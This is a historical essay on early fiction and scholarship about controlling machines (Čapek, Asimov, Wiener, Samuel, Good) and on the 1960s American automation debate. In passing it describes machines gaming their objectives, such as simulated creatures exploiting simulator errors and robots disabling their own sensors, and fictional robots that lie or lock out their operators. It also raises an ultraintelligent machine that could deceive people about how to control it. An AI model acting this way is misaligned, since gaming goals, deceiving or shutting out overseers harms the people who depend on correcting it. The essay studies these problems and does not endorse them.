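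Most of these writers treated the rise of intelligent machines as inevitable. Taylor and Dorin found that only Karel Čapek seriously considered whether people might control how the machines reproduced. The physicist J. D. Bernal may also deserve some credit. Taylor and Dorin quote him as writing in 1929 that people would not allow artificial life to evolve freely except in experiments, but he did not say how anyone would enforce this. They acknowledge that they searched mainly in English, so they may have missed other exceptions.

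### Forster's failing Machine

E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, but he wrote about human dependence on a machine, not about machines as a rival species. In *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, and the Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. Their own authorities make it hard to leave by killing babies who look likely to grow up strong and, later, abolishing the respirators that let people visit the surface.

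Nobody understands the whole Machine. Its designers left full instructions, but each of their successors has learned only a part. When Vashti, a lecturer, hears gasping noises in her music, she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which handles repairs. It promises to fix the fault shortly. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that it accepts complaints only through the Committee of the Mending Apparatus.

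The faults multiply, and people get used to them. Vashti comes to hear the gasps as part of the melody. Others put up with mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater. Then the beds stop arriving, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. A famous lecturer asks everyone to be patient with it. Soon afterwards communication breaks down worldwide, the air and light fail, and the people underground die.

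The story is the clearest case of dependence because a takeover would make the disaster no worse. The Machine's repair worms drag Vashti's son Kuno back underground when he escapes, and kill a woman who comes to help him, but everyone else dies because the Machine breaks down. People notice the early faults, but the committees do not act on their reports, and in time people stop reporting.

Still, there is little reason to think the story affected how anyone ran a real system at the time. Engelsberg Ideas' *Great Books* notes that readers mostly ignored it for much of the twentieth century, and that in 1962 the critic K. W. Gransden thought it the most tedious of Forster's stories.

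### Čapek's manufactured workers

Čapek's play *R.U.R.* was an immediate success. It opened in Prague in 1921 and in New York in 1922, and gave English the word "robot". Čapek's brother Josef had suggested the word, from the Czech *robota*, meaning drudgery or forced labour. The play's robots are made in a factory from artificial living matter, not metal. Ars Technica's *A "robot" should be chemical, not steel* (2024) reports that in 1935 Čapek was still complaining about the mechanical kind that people had come to call robots.

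The company Rossum's Universal Robots sells robots that cost little, want nothing and produce two and a half times as much as a person. Its general manager, Domin, dreams of freeing everyone from labour. Employers buy robots by the hundred thousand, and human workers lose their jobs. When the workers rise up, governments buy robots as soldiers and use them to crush the uprising. People stop having children. Then one of the company's scientists gives some robots feelings such as pain and irritability, and the robots come to despise their masters and revolt.

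By the end, the robots have surrounded the factory with the last people alive inside. These people can bargain only with the secret formula for living matter, which the robots need because they will wear out and leave no successors without it. But Domin's wife, Helena, has already burned the formula, hoping to stop the making of robots. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

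*Robot Makes Free*, an essay in Radical Philosophy, argues that the mistake in *R.U.R.* comes long before the robots are given feelings, though a spectator might blame that decision. It traces the play to "The System", a story the Čapek brothers published in 1911, in which a factory owner decides that a worker's soul slows production and has to be removed. In the play, too, the robots are ruining human workers while they are still perfectly obedient. Shareholders want dividends and governments want soldiers, so nobody with the power to stop production has a reason to. Karel Čapek supported a human-centred reading. According to an introduction to *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, he wrote after a public discussion of the play in London that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

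The critic Louis Chude-Sokei reads the play differently, as expressing imperial fears of slave revolt, like the fear Canning appealed to in 1824. *Robot Makes Free* replies that Čapek would have made the humans morally better if he had wanted white audiences to side with them. The reply isn't conclusive, because slave owners who knew they were in the wrong had more reason to fear revolt. In either reading, better safeguards inside the robots would have prevented the massacre but not the unemployment.

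### Asimov's laws and the robot that ran in circles

Isaac Asimov began writing robot stories in 1939, when he was nineteen. He was tired of plots in which a scientist builds a robot and the robot destroys him, and he later called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex". He objected that people would engineer robots with safeguards, just as they put hilts on knives and safety valves on pressure cookers.

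Asimov set out those safeguards, the Three Laws of Robotics, in "Runaround", published in March 1942. The European Parliament would cite them in its 2017 resolution. The first law forbids a robot to injure a person or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Asimov credited the wording to his editor, John W. Campbell, who had written "The Last Evolution". Campbell said he had only picked the laws out of stories Asimov had already written.

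"Runaround" is set on Mercury, where two engineers, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Hours later they find Speedy circling the pool and babbling comic verse.

The laws work like forces of different strengths. Donovan gave his order casually, so the second law pulls Speedy only weakly towards the pool. Gas near the pool can corrode him, so the third law pushes him away, and the manufacturer made that law stronger than usual because Speedy was expensive. The pull stays the same, but the push grows as he gets closer, and at a certain distance the two are equal. If he steps inward, the danger drives him back, and if he steps outward, the order draws him in again. The balance is the same all the way round the pool, so he runs in a circle.

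The engineers first try to shift the balance by using a chemical to make more of the dangerous gas, but Speedy retreats and settles into a new balance. Powell then walks out into the deadly heat, where only Speedy can reach him in time. The first law outweighs the other two, so Speedy rescues him. Once Powell has recovered, they send Speedy to a different pool with a much firmer order, and he brings back the selenium.

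The trouble with Speedy comes from a vague order and a safety setting that someone had adjusted to protect an investment. No part of him is broken, and no one has disobeyed a rule. The men have no reliable way to interrupt him, so one of them has to risk his life to get the robot's attention.

Most of the early robot stories involve similar problems. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells everyone what they want to hear. In "Reason", from the same year, a robot on a space station refuses to believe that humans built it and shuts the engineers out of the control room. It then runs the station perfectly, so the engineers leave it in charge even though they can no longer control it.

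The laws could also fail because people changed them. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), researchers work near low levels of radiation, and their robots keep rushing in to save them even though the danger is not serious. So the manufacturer supplies some robots without the part of the first law that forbids standing by while a person comes to harm. An irritated researcher tells one of these to get lost, and it hides among 62 identical robots. Steamboat engineers had held down their safety valves for much the same reason, because the safeguard interfered with their work.

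## Giant brains, Wiener's warning and the replies, 1945 to 1965

Four years after "Runaround" appeared, newspaper readers learned about a real electronic machine. On 14 February 1946 the US Army invited reporters to the University of Pennsylvania to see ENIAC, a 30-ton computer with more than 17,000 vacuum tubes. Engineers had built it in secret to calculate the paths of shells. The mathematician Arthur Burks told the reporters he would add 5,000 numbers and pushed a button. ENIAC finished before the reporters had looked up. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that needed 30 seconds to reach its target.

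### Electronic brains in the newspapers

Many of the next day's headlines called ENIAC a brain. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, examined 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947, concentrating on the headlines. She also found references to robots and wizards, and a Philadelphia paper that said the machine "Thinks Faster than Einstein". The Los Alamos Times called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein" as praise for doing so much arithmetic without human error. Newspapers printed photographs of small figures among walls of wires and switches, and Martin thought these people seemed to be serving the machine, as in Fritz Lang's 1927 film *Metropolis*.

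The people who knew the machine objected at once to comparisons with a brain. The War Department told reporters that ENIAC did not replace original human thinking. John Mauchly, one of its inventors, explained to a high-school student that the machine could do arithmetic but not algebra, so somebody had to work out the steps first. In November 1946 the British physicist Douglas Hartree wrote to The Times of London to complain about the phrase "electronic brain". The British press continued to use the phrase after the paper printed his letter.

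Martin argues that such headlines shaped public attitudes for decades. Surveys in 1963, 1971, 1981 and 1991 found that a significant number of people still saw computers as awesome thinking machines. They agreed, for example, that there was no limit to what the machines could do, or that electronic brains were strange and frightening. The only evidence that the headlines affected opinion is that these statements resemble them. The first survey came 17 years after the press conference, when people had also seen films, advertisements and computers at work, and nobody compared those who had read the 1946 coverage with those who had not.

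Manufacturers sent mixed messages. Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, had insisted on a stainless steel case with blinking lights to make the Harvard Mark I, a calculator unveiled in 1944, look futuristic. By about 1960, after its sales staff reported that "thinking machines" frightened customers, IBM was stressing that a computer does only what people tell it to do. But in 1961 Dause Bibby, the president of Remington Rand, repeated a boast that one top American physicist with a large computer could out-produce 1,000 Russian engineers.

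Describing the computer as an obedient calculator was a good answer to the fear that machines would rebel, but it did not address the fear that a machine would do harm by following its instructions literally.

### Berkeley and Turing

Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, embraced the word "brain", which Hartree disliked. His *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949) was the first book about electronic computers for a general audience. According to *Conjoined Twins*, a historian's column on the origins of AI, Berkeley counted a machine as a mechanical brain if it handled information, moved it from one part to another and flexibly controlled the order of its own operations. Readers could build one, called Simon, from relays, two light bulbs and two homemade tape readers.

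By that definition, thinking machines already existed, so Berkeley went straight on to their effects, with one chapter on what they might do for people and another on how society might control them. *We Have Never Been Digital*, an earlier column in the same series, lists some of his forecasts, including automatic lawnmowers, machine translation and a cooking machine that ran on program tapes. Berkeley also asked what he should do when a robot made the skills he had spent years developing worthless. That worry would be just as serious if the robot never revolted and were no cleverer than Simon.

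AI researchers later narrowed the broad definition of "thinking" to tasks that were hard to program, such as proving theorems or using language. Ordinary office computers no longer counted as thinking machines, which may have made it easier to treat control as a problem for the distant future.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found the theory of computing, changed his emphasis in these years. In 1946 a newspaper quoted him as rejecting any notion that a machine could completely replace the human brain. In a 1951 lecture to a discussion group in Manchester, he argued that a machine could learn from experience under a teacher, much as a child does. Near the end he assumed, for the sake of argument, that such machines were possible, and considered the consequences. He expected opposition from religious people and from intellectuals afraid for their jobs. He said that once machines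 had begun to think, they would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

Turing's reasons support his claim that machines would think better than people. His claim that they would take control needs a further argument, because the best thinkers do not usually run countries. He took that second claim from a novel whose author had called the idea absurd. In a BBC talk the same year, Turing mentioned controlling machines by turning off the power at strategic moments, but he did not discuss whether people would know when those moments had come. He thought people would feel humbled even if they kept control.

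### The program that beat its programmer

Norbert Wiener made that question central to a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959, a version of which Science published the following May. He wanted to refute the common reassurance that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, so they can always step in and change what it does. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) accepted that people can perhaps, in principle, understand any machine they build. But he argued that they may need years to do so, and the machine may finish its task in the meantime.

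Wiener's main evidence was a program for playing checkers (draughts), written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. In Wiener's description, such programs score each legal move on several features, such as the number of pieces, their freedom to move and their command of the board. They multiply each score by a weight, add the results and play the move with the highest total.

Changing the weights can change which move is chosen. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book published in 1964, Wiener gives two sample sets of weights for command, mobility and pieces: 10, 3 and 2, and 9, 4 and 4. Suppose one move scores two for command and nothing for the rest, while another scores one for command, one for mobility and two for pieces. The first move wins by 20 to 17 with the first set of weights but loses by 18 to 21 with the second.

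A learning program examines the games it has played and shifts its weights towards those associated with winning. The programmer chooses the features and the method of adjustment, but not the final weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such a program could play markedly better than its programmer.

The contest was closer than this suggests. Wiener added in *God and Golem, Inc.* that Samuel was no expert and could beat the program again with a little more instruction and practice. Burck (1964) reported in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* that the program now beat Samuel consistently. In either case, Samuel still controlled the program when he lost. He had set its goal, and he could look at its weights and switch it off. The checkers match proves that a maker may fail to foresee what a machine will do, which was enough to refute the usual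 form of the reassurance. Wiener needed further arguments to show that this could be dangerous.

### Why stopping it may come too late

One step in Wiener's argument was that when a machine learns, its designer loses an effective grasp of many of the stages by which it reaches its conclusions. Samuel could see that a weight was 4, but to know why it was no longer 3 he would have had to go back through many games. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war, recalled a related suggestion he had made earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He had suggested that people would tend to describe a machine as making a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision.

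Wiener then argued that a machine could act before a person could react, even if it was no cleverer than the person, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can stop it.

Speed matters most when people also lack information, which Wiener illustrated with locomotor ataxia. A patient with this disease may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand, because they can no longer sense where their limbs are or whether they are about to fall. Wiener argued that this can be as disabling as paralysis. Similarly, the owner of a machine may have a working off switch but not know that it is time to use it.

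His example from business was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner could go bankrupt from a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. To illustrate with invented figures, if the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and customers buy 8,000, after 180 days the owner has 360,000 unsold bottles and has paid for the glass, fuel and storage. The machines have worked perfectly throughout, and the owner could have turned them off on any of those days.

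The factory has two separate faults. Its goal leaves out sales, and the owner finds out about the unsold stock too late. A weekly stock report would have alerted the owner after about 14,000 surplus bottles, even with the same goal. If the goal had counted only bottles sold, the late report would have done much less harm. The factory does not have to learn, think or work at electronic speed to cause this harm, so the danger is wider than Wiener's discussion of learning machines implies, though ordinary management can often deal with it.

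Wiener worried most about nuclear war, where people would discover a machine's mistake too late to correct it. He thought it quite likely that armed forces would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its own survival.

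Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt in time need to be certain that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". He did not claim that every machine needs a perfect statement of human wishes. People usually get what they want by checking their progress and correcting their course, and a rough goal is enough as long as they can do this.

### An apprentice, a genie and a monkey's paw

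Wiener illustrates his argument in Science with three tales, each for a different purpose. He uses the flood in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" to show why timing matters. Wiener remarks that if the boy had needed to search his master's books for the spell that stops the broom, he might have drowned before he found it. The spell existed, as did the factory's off switch, but the boy needed to have it ready in advance.

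In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a couple own a charm that grants three wishes. They ask for £200. A man from the factory where their son works tells them that the machinery has killed their son and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy. They wish him back, hear his ghost at the door and use the last wish to send it away. Wiener thought the couple's mistake was to ask for the money without adding the condition that their son should live.

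Wiener introduces the genie as another example of magic that takes orders too literally, but it fits badly. In the *Arabian Nights*, the genie has vowed to kill whoever frees it from its jar, and the fisherman who frees it has given it no order. He saves himself by daring the genie to prove that it can fit back inside. The danger in this story is the captive's hostility, which calls for secure confinement.

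Even the monkey's paw is less like a machine than Wiener suggested. In his retelling, a holy man gave the paw its power to prove the folly of defying fate, so its wishes go wrong by design. A machine with a badly stated goal has no such aim. It would kill the wisher's son only if its search happened to find that doing so was a way to get the £200. How often that would happen depends on the machine and its surroundings, so a horror story can't establish it.

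The argument does not depend on the tales. The checkers example shows that programs can surprise their makers, the patient with ataxia shows why an off switch may be useless, and the bottle factory shows how a reasonable-sounding goal can ruin the factory's owner. None of these examples shows that disaster is likely, or that it would be as bad as a death in the family or the end of a nation. The tales provide that sense of scale, and readers who find the argument frightening are probably responding partly to Jacobs's story.

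### Handles, critics and failsafe devices

*God and Golem, Inc.* proposes several remedies. Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle for taking over if it headed for a tree. He thought a translation program should offer several versions of a sentence for a human expert to choose from. In medicine, he wanted machines to pick out facts for a doctor to use, because he expected that letting them complete the diagnosis alone would sooner or later cause many deaths.

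Wiener was more cautious about failsafe devices, which make a machine break down harmlessly. A designer can, for example, make a pump fail by emptying itself of water instead of exploding. Such devices work against a danger that engineers already understand, but Wiener thought they had very little value against one that nobody has recognised, because the designer would not know which way to make the machine fail.

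In the book, Wiener also blamed people who want machines to take responsibility for their decisions. He compared them with a firing squad in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that each soldier can believe he did not kill anyone. An official might treat a computer's order to launch in the same way. Better instructions and a working way to stop the machine would not help, because such an official has a reason not to intervene.

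The book's title refers to the golem, and Wiener calls the machine the modern counterpart of the golem of Prague, but none of his reasoning depends on the legend.

### The programmer's reply

In September 1960, four months after Wiener's article, Science published a refutation by Samuel, who had written the checkers program. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Its apparent intentions, in his view, are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer has specified.

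Samuel was right that his program did not want anything, and he had reason to distrust an argument that relied on stories about genies. Looking for a will in the machine can also distract from the people who chose its goal. But Wiener's argument did not require a will, since the owner of his bottle factory goes bankrupt even though the factory has none. The danger comes from what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions", because a program may correctly derive a step from its goal that the programmer would have forbidden if asked.

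Samuel also wrongly assumed that because he had written the rules behind the program's skill, he knew what those rules would produce. His defeats by the program show that he did not understand everything it had learned, even though he understood how it learned. He told Burck that people who want to make a machine seem smarter than themselves must first be smarter than the machine, yet he was an ordinary checkers player whose program had learned to beat him.

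Samuel's explanation of his losses to his checkers program nearly concedes Wiener's point about time. He told Burck that the machine used no technique unknown to people and won through memory, accuracy and speed. In a few seconds it made an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. This is harmless in checkers, but if the analysis ended in an order to fire a missile, nobody could check it before the missile left.

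Samuel conceded little over the next two decades. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1964 he admitted one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that could act independently of people. He put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. He worked for IBM, which by then had a commercial reason to calm the public, but he remained confident after he left. In comments written at Stanford 17 years after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation".

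The same comments show how much the two men agreed. Samuel praised a 1952 paper in which Wiener had attributed the danger to human stupidity built into machines, not to any independent will. Samuel still thought this was correct. Wiener's 1960 article is largely consistent with that view, since a badly chosen goal is a human mistake. Wiener had added that machines could carry out the mistake too fast for people to correct it.

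Others at the time thought people might stop trying to correct the machines. Burck summarised an article in Science by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who feared that a computer's neat, decisive answers would tempt people to skip judgements of value, and that military systems would react before the officers in charge had time to decide. Burck answered that the existence of such warnings was evidence that people would probably heed them, but Congress had taken decades to act on warnings about steamboats. His better point was that a company that left its decisions to a machine would lose business to smarter competitors, though a government that has started a war has no such competitor to correct it.

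### Elkus and the demon

Samuel objected to Wiener's genie because machines have no will. Adam Elkus, who writes about military technology, later objected to another of Wiener's comparisons. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener asks how God could lose a contest with the Devil, whom God created, and compares this to a programmer losing to a program. In *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019), Elkus grants that the comparison helped people see that a creation can outplay its maker by mechanical adjustment alone, provided that the legal moves are known and there is a way to score them.

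Elkus thinks the demon metaphor has since become misleading. Later writers made the demon resemble a film monster, with motives nobody can fathom and the ability to see through every human plan and find the flaw in every container. Anyone who accepts this description has already assumed that nothing can stop the demon. Funding research to make it safe then seems inadequate, and the debate turns to increasingly strange thought experiments.

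The bottle factory example supports Elkus's argument because it contains no opponent. An owner who imagined a demon in the machinery might build thicker walls but still not ask for a stock report. Games are also a poor model for much of life, as Wiener knew. He compared badly defined activities to the croquet match in *Alice in Wonderland*, where the Queen keeps changing the rules and winning has no meaning.

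But some of Elkus's examples count against giving up the image of the demon altogether. He mentions simulated creatures that "learned" to walk by exploiting errors in the simulator, and robots that disabled their own sensors so they would detect no more work. These failures happened because a search found a loophole, not because someone neglected a stock report. An engineer who thinks like an opponent is more likely to find such a loophole before the search does. The image does harm when people take its exaggerations as facts about every machine.

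Elkus also objects that the apprentice's story takes the side of the person who gives the order, when most people never give one. He describes a teenager whose old, insecure laptop secretly records her through its camera, microphone and keyboard. She had no part in designing it and cannot afford to replace it. Following Winner, Elkus also thinks dependence may be the darkest problem. Armed forces hand decisions to machines to keep up with enemies who have done the same, and they can lose control this way even if no computer is plotting anything. Wiener's handle would be of little use to the teenager, who would not know she needed it, or to an army that believed it would lose the war by slowing down.

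### Good's docile machine

Good looked forward to machines that could improve on their makers. In his 1962 essay he reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one like a baby at many times the cost, and one like a baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. An "explosive" development in science would follow. He guessed that this would happen in 1978, but added that his expectations might be wrong.

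Good wanted there to be eventually only one such "oracle", under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If the first two were American and Russian, he supposed that they would communicate by satellite and decide to join into a single machine, which he called a possible route to world government. He did not explain how the United Nations would control a machine that had made such a decision for itself. The film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* later told almost the same story as a catastrophe.

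By 1965 Good had sharpened his argument in an article on the first "ultraintelligent machine", which he defined as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

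The explosion does not follow from the definition alone. Progress could be slow if each machine were harder to design than the last, or had to wait for factories and experiments. The condition at the end raises a separate difficulty, because people would depend on the machine to tell them how to control it, and would have to trust its answer before they had that control. An honest machine and a deceptive one could give the same advice, and people much less intelligent than either might not be able to tell them apart.

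Wiener had doubted that a highly intelligent machine would also be docile. In his 1960 article he pointed out that slaveholders wanted their slaves to be both clever and subservient, and that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. The analogy is imperfect, because a slave has a life of his own to protect and a machine might not. But Good offered no method for making his machine docile. He found it curious that people so seldom raised the point outside science fiction, and he thought science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

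## The American automation scare and the 1966 commission

While Good was imagining machines smarter than their makers, many American workers worried that ordinary machines would take their jobs.

"Automation" was a new word after the Second World War, and people used it loosely. In car factories it meant machinery that moved parts from one production step to the next without anyone handling them. Others reserved the word for machines that corrected themselves, such as a lathe that measured each part and adjusted its cutting tools as they wore down. An essay in The American Interest (2020) credits the consultant John Diebold with a wider meaning, redesigning a company's whole process, and sometimes its product, to suit the machines. Electronics manufacturers, for example, printed circuits on boards so that workers had few wires to connect.

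Michael (1962) later coined the title word of *Cybernation* from Wiener's "cybernetics", to cover automation and computers together. He suspected that the combination differed from earlier machinery in kind as well as degree, and quoted Wiener on the checkers program to show that such machines might not stay under their makers' control.

Rising unemployment made these words alarming. The rate was about 3 per cent when the Korean War ended in 1953. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress recounted in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) that each recovery from a recession then left unemployment higher than the one before. Some economists blamed weak demand for goods and services, while others thought machines were permanently eliminating jobs.

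### The hearings of 1955

Congress first looked into automation when jobs were plentiful. In October 1955 a subcommittee led by Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat, began nine days of hearings with company presidents, union leaders and scientists. In its report, *Automation and Technological Change* (Joint Committee on the Economic Report, 1955), the subcommittee noted that no witness had opposed automation, not even the union leaders.

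The subcommittee expected the change to cause some hardship. A middle-aged worker's skill might become obsolete overnight. The railways' switch from steam to diesel engines had helped cause lasting unemployment in Altoona, Pennsylvania, and the subcommittee had heard that automation in Detroit meant lost jobs in South Bend, Indiana. But its greatest worry was a shortage of scientists, engineers and skilled workers, at a time when the Soviet Union was training engineers faster than the United States.

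The subcommittee mainly recommended keeping the economy growing, so that people who lost one job could find another. It also wanted better schools, job-finding services and economic statistics, and it told companies to deduct the cost of retraining displaced workers from their savings from automation. It saw no need for major new economic legislation, because the Employment Act of 1946 already committed the government to promoting employment. But it warned that a recession could make the adjustment much harder.

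### Recession and the retraining Act

Two recessions followed, and by May 1961 unemployment had reached 7.1 per cent. That February, Time magazine had published "The Automation Jobless", which the blog Conversable Economist excerpts at length. According to the article, nobody had separated the jobs lost to machines from those lost to the slump, but many labour experts put much of the blame on automation.

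In May 1961, in the speech that proposed a Moon landing, President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for training several hundred thousand people whose skills automation and industrial change had made obsolete. Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act in March 1962.

Retraining helps when employers have vacancies that the unemployed lack the skills to fill. If there are too few vacancies, it mostly changes who gets them. The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress later reported that the economic returns on training under the Act covered its cost. That is a good reason to run such courses, but it doesn't show that a lack of skills had caused the high unemployment. As work became easier to find, officials gave more of the training places to poor and young people who had never had a steady job, and fewer to experienced workers whom machines had displaced.

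### The "Triple Revolution"

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Johnson a memorandum arguing that retraining and similar measures were bound to fall short. The committee's members were mostly left-wing writers, academics and activists, among them the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and cybernation, and most of the memorandum dealt with cybernation.

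Its argument started from the premise that most households could buy things only because someone in them had a job. Automatic machines could now produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour, and they were improving too fast for many workers to keep up. People who lost their jobs to machines could afford very little, so businesses sold less and laid off more workers. The country could therefore have both idle factories and poor families, even though it was able to supply everyone.

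As evidence, the committee noted that output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, while official unemployment stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. It thought many people had stopped looking for work, and that the true number who wanted it was over eight million, twice the official count. It called promises of jobs to the people most exposed to cybernation "a cruel and dangerous hoax".

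The committee mainly proposed giving every individual and family an adequate income as a right, whether or not they worked. For the transition, it proposed training an extra 100,000 teachers a year, spending at least $2 billion a year on public works, and building up to a million low-cost homes annually. It also wanted the government to use licences to regulate the speed and direction of cybernation. Boggs and the economist Robert Theobald signed the memorandum but disagreed with its proposals for the transition. They expected machines to fill the new conventional jobs too, so they thought a plan to create such jobs belonged to the old economy.

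The memorandum described cybernation as reorganising society "to meet its own needs", the idea of runaway technology that Winner later examined. But it did not present people as helpless. It called for elected governments to plan the economy, and it opposed slowing technology merely to give industry time to adapt.

Congress created a national commission five months after this memorandum, but the memorandum did not lead to it, because the proposal was older. *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower, 1964) reprints a resolution for a commission on automation that Senator Jacob Javits had introduced in July 1963. In the letter it sent with the memorandum, the committee praised the plan for a commission but predicted that it would not be enough.

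### What the commission found

Johnson signed the law creating the commission on 19 August 1964, when unemployment was 5.1 per cent. The 14 members included union presidents, company heads, the sociologist Daniel Bell and the economist Robert Solow. One member, John Snyder, ran a company that made automation equipment. He died in 1965, and Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM replaced him. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers because IBM sold them.

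The commission wrote that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". It distinguished how many people were out of work from which people were, two questions that the public debate had treated as one. It held that total demand mainly determined the number, while technology did much to determine whose jobs disappeared and where.

The commission reasoned that if workers produce more per hour and there are also more workers, total output has to grow fast enough to employ them all. Output per hour across the whole economy was rising by about 2.8 per cent a year, and the commission expected the labour force to grow by 1.9 per cent. Working hours were falling by 0.3 or 0.4 per cent, which spread the work among slightly more people. So output had to grow by rather more than 4 per cent a year just to stop unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960 it had grown by only 2.4 per cent a year. Because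 productivity was growing more slowly in those years, another 0.4 points would have kept unemployment steady.

This sum can't prove that weak demand caused the unemployment. The commission acknowledged that slower productivity growth would have balanced it just as well. It chose to act on demand because holding back productivity would also hold back wages and living standards. Calling unemployment a failure of demand was therefore partly a decision about which cause the government should change.

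After Congress cut taxes early in 1964, people and businesses spent more, and unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent by the time the commission finished its report, published in February 1966. It fell even though companies kept installing machines. Workers with the least schooling gained most. In 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6 to 5.9 per cent among people with no more than eight years of school, but only from 1.5 to 1.4 per cent among college graduates. If the new machines had made unskilled people unemployable, the least-schooled workers should have gained least. The commission compared the labour market to a queue in which employers hire from the front, often using education as a rough test, and go further back only when they need more people.

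The commission also doubted that there had been a revolution in production. Output per hour in private business had grown by 3.2 per cent a year since 1947, compared with 2 per cent in the 35 years before the end of the war. But much of the difference came from farming, and without it the rate had risen only from 2 to 2.5 per cent. Even so, at 3 per cent a year, output per hour doubles in about 24 years, well within a working life. The commission thought this was enough to explain why people felt that everything was changing.

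Some members disliked the report's tone. Three union leaders and two other members wrote that the report lacked urgency. Philip Sporn, of the American Electric Power Company, complained that it gave too little credit to technology.

### What became of the recommendations

The commission rejected the memorandum's diagnosis but recommended some of the same remedies. It wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, starting with $2 billion for about 500,000 public service jobs. It also called for a guaranteed floor under family income, but asked Congress only to study a "negative income tax", under which the Treasury would pay people whose income fell below a set level. Estimates of the cost ran from $2 billion a year to more than $20 billion. The commission justified the floor by saying that the country could now afford it and that some people could not work, so its case did not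 depend on machines causing mass unemployment.

Other proposals included 14 years of free public education, a national computer system to match people with jobs, and a federal takeover of state-run employment offices.

Unemployment kept falling and reached 3.4 per cent by the end of the decade. Spending on the Vietnam War was pushing up prices, and Congress funded neither the 500,000 jobs nor the income floor the commission had proposed. The states kept control of their employment offices.

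Some of the commission's ideas came back when conditions changed. In 1970 Congress created permanent extended benefits for the long-term unemployed, which the commission had urged. Congress also funded public service jobs from 1971, after unemployment had risen again, until the early 1980s. President Nixon proposed a minimum income for families with children in 1969, and the House of Representatives passed it twice, but the Senate did not. In 1972 Congress created a national income floor for elderly, blind or disabled people. The similarity between the commission's report and these later laws is weak evidence of its influence, because economists such as Milton Friedman and James Tobin were already arguing for income guarantees.

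### Unfounded, or only early?

In 2014, Conversable Economist called the fear of chronic unemployment from automation unfounded. That is right for the country as a whole in the 1960s. The memorandum had said that unemployment among Black Americans could not be expected to fall substantially, but within two years the commission reported that Black workers had gained more than their share from job growth.

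Some workers and places did suffer heavy job losses. Employment in coal mining fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1954, and a low national unemployment rate was little help to a miner of fifty in a town with one mine. The number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, largely because farms produced much more per hour of labour. Many of those who left had little schooling and met racial discrimination in the cities, where, as the commission put it, they exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto.

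The alarmists may have been right but early. The American Interest argues roughly this, saying that automation began to take a heavy toll on American industry after the recession of 1973–74, when hardly anyone was still debating it. The machines of the early 1960s were certainly less capable than their publicity claimed. General Motors put an industrial robot to work in 1961, but few other manufacturers wanted to buy one. However, the memorandum had predicted a growing class of people with no work at all, whereas the harm that came later was that workers in the middle of the pay scale lost ground to those above and below them. A forecast is also very hard to refute if its defenders can always move the date.

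The commission's confidence did not hold up well either. In December 1966, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books pointed out that it had not asked what would happen if extra spending raised wages and prices instead of employment. In 1975, after a jump in oil prices, unemployment averaged 8.5 per cent while prices were still rising fast, and more spending risked worsening inflation.

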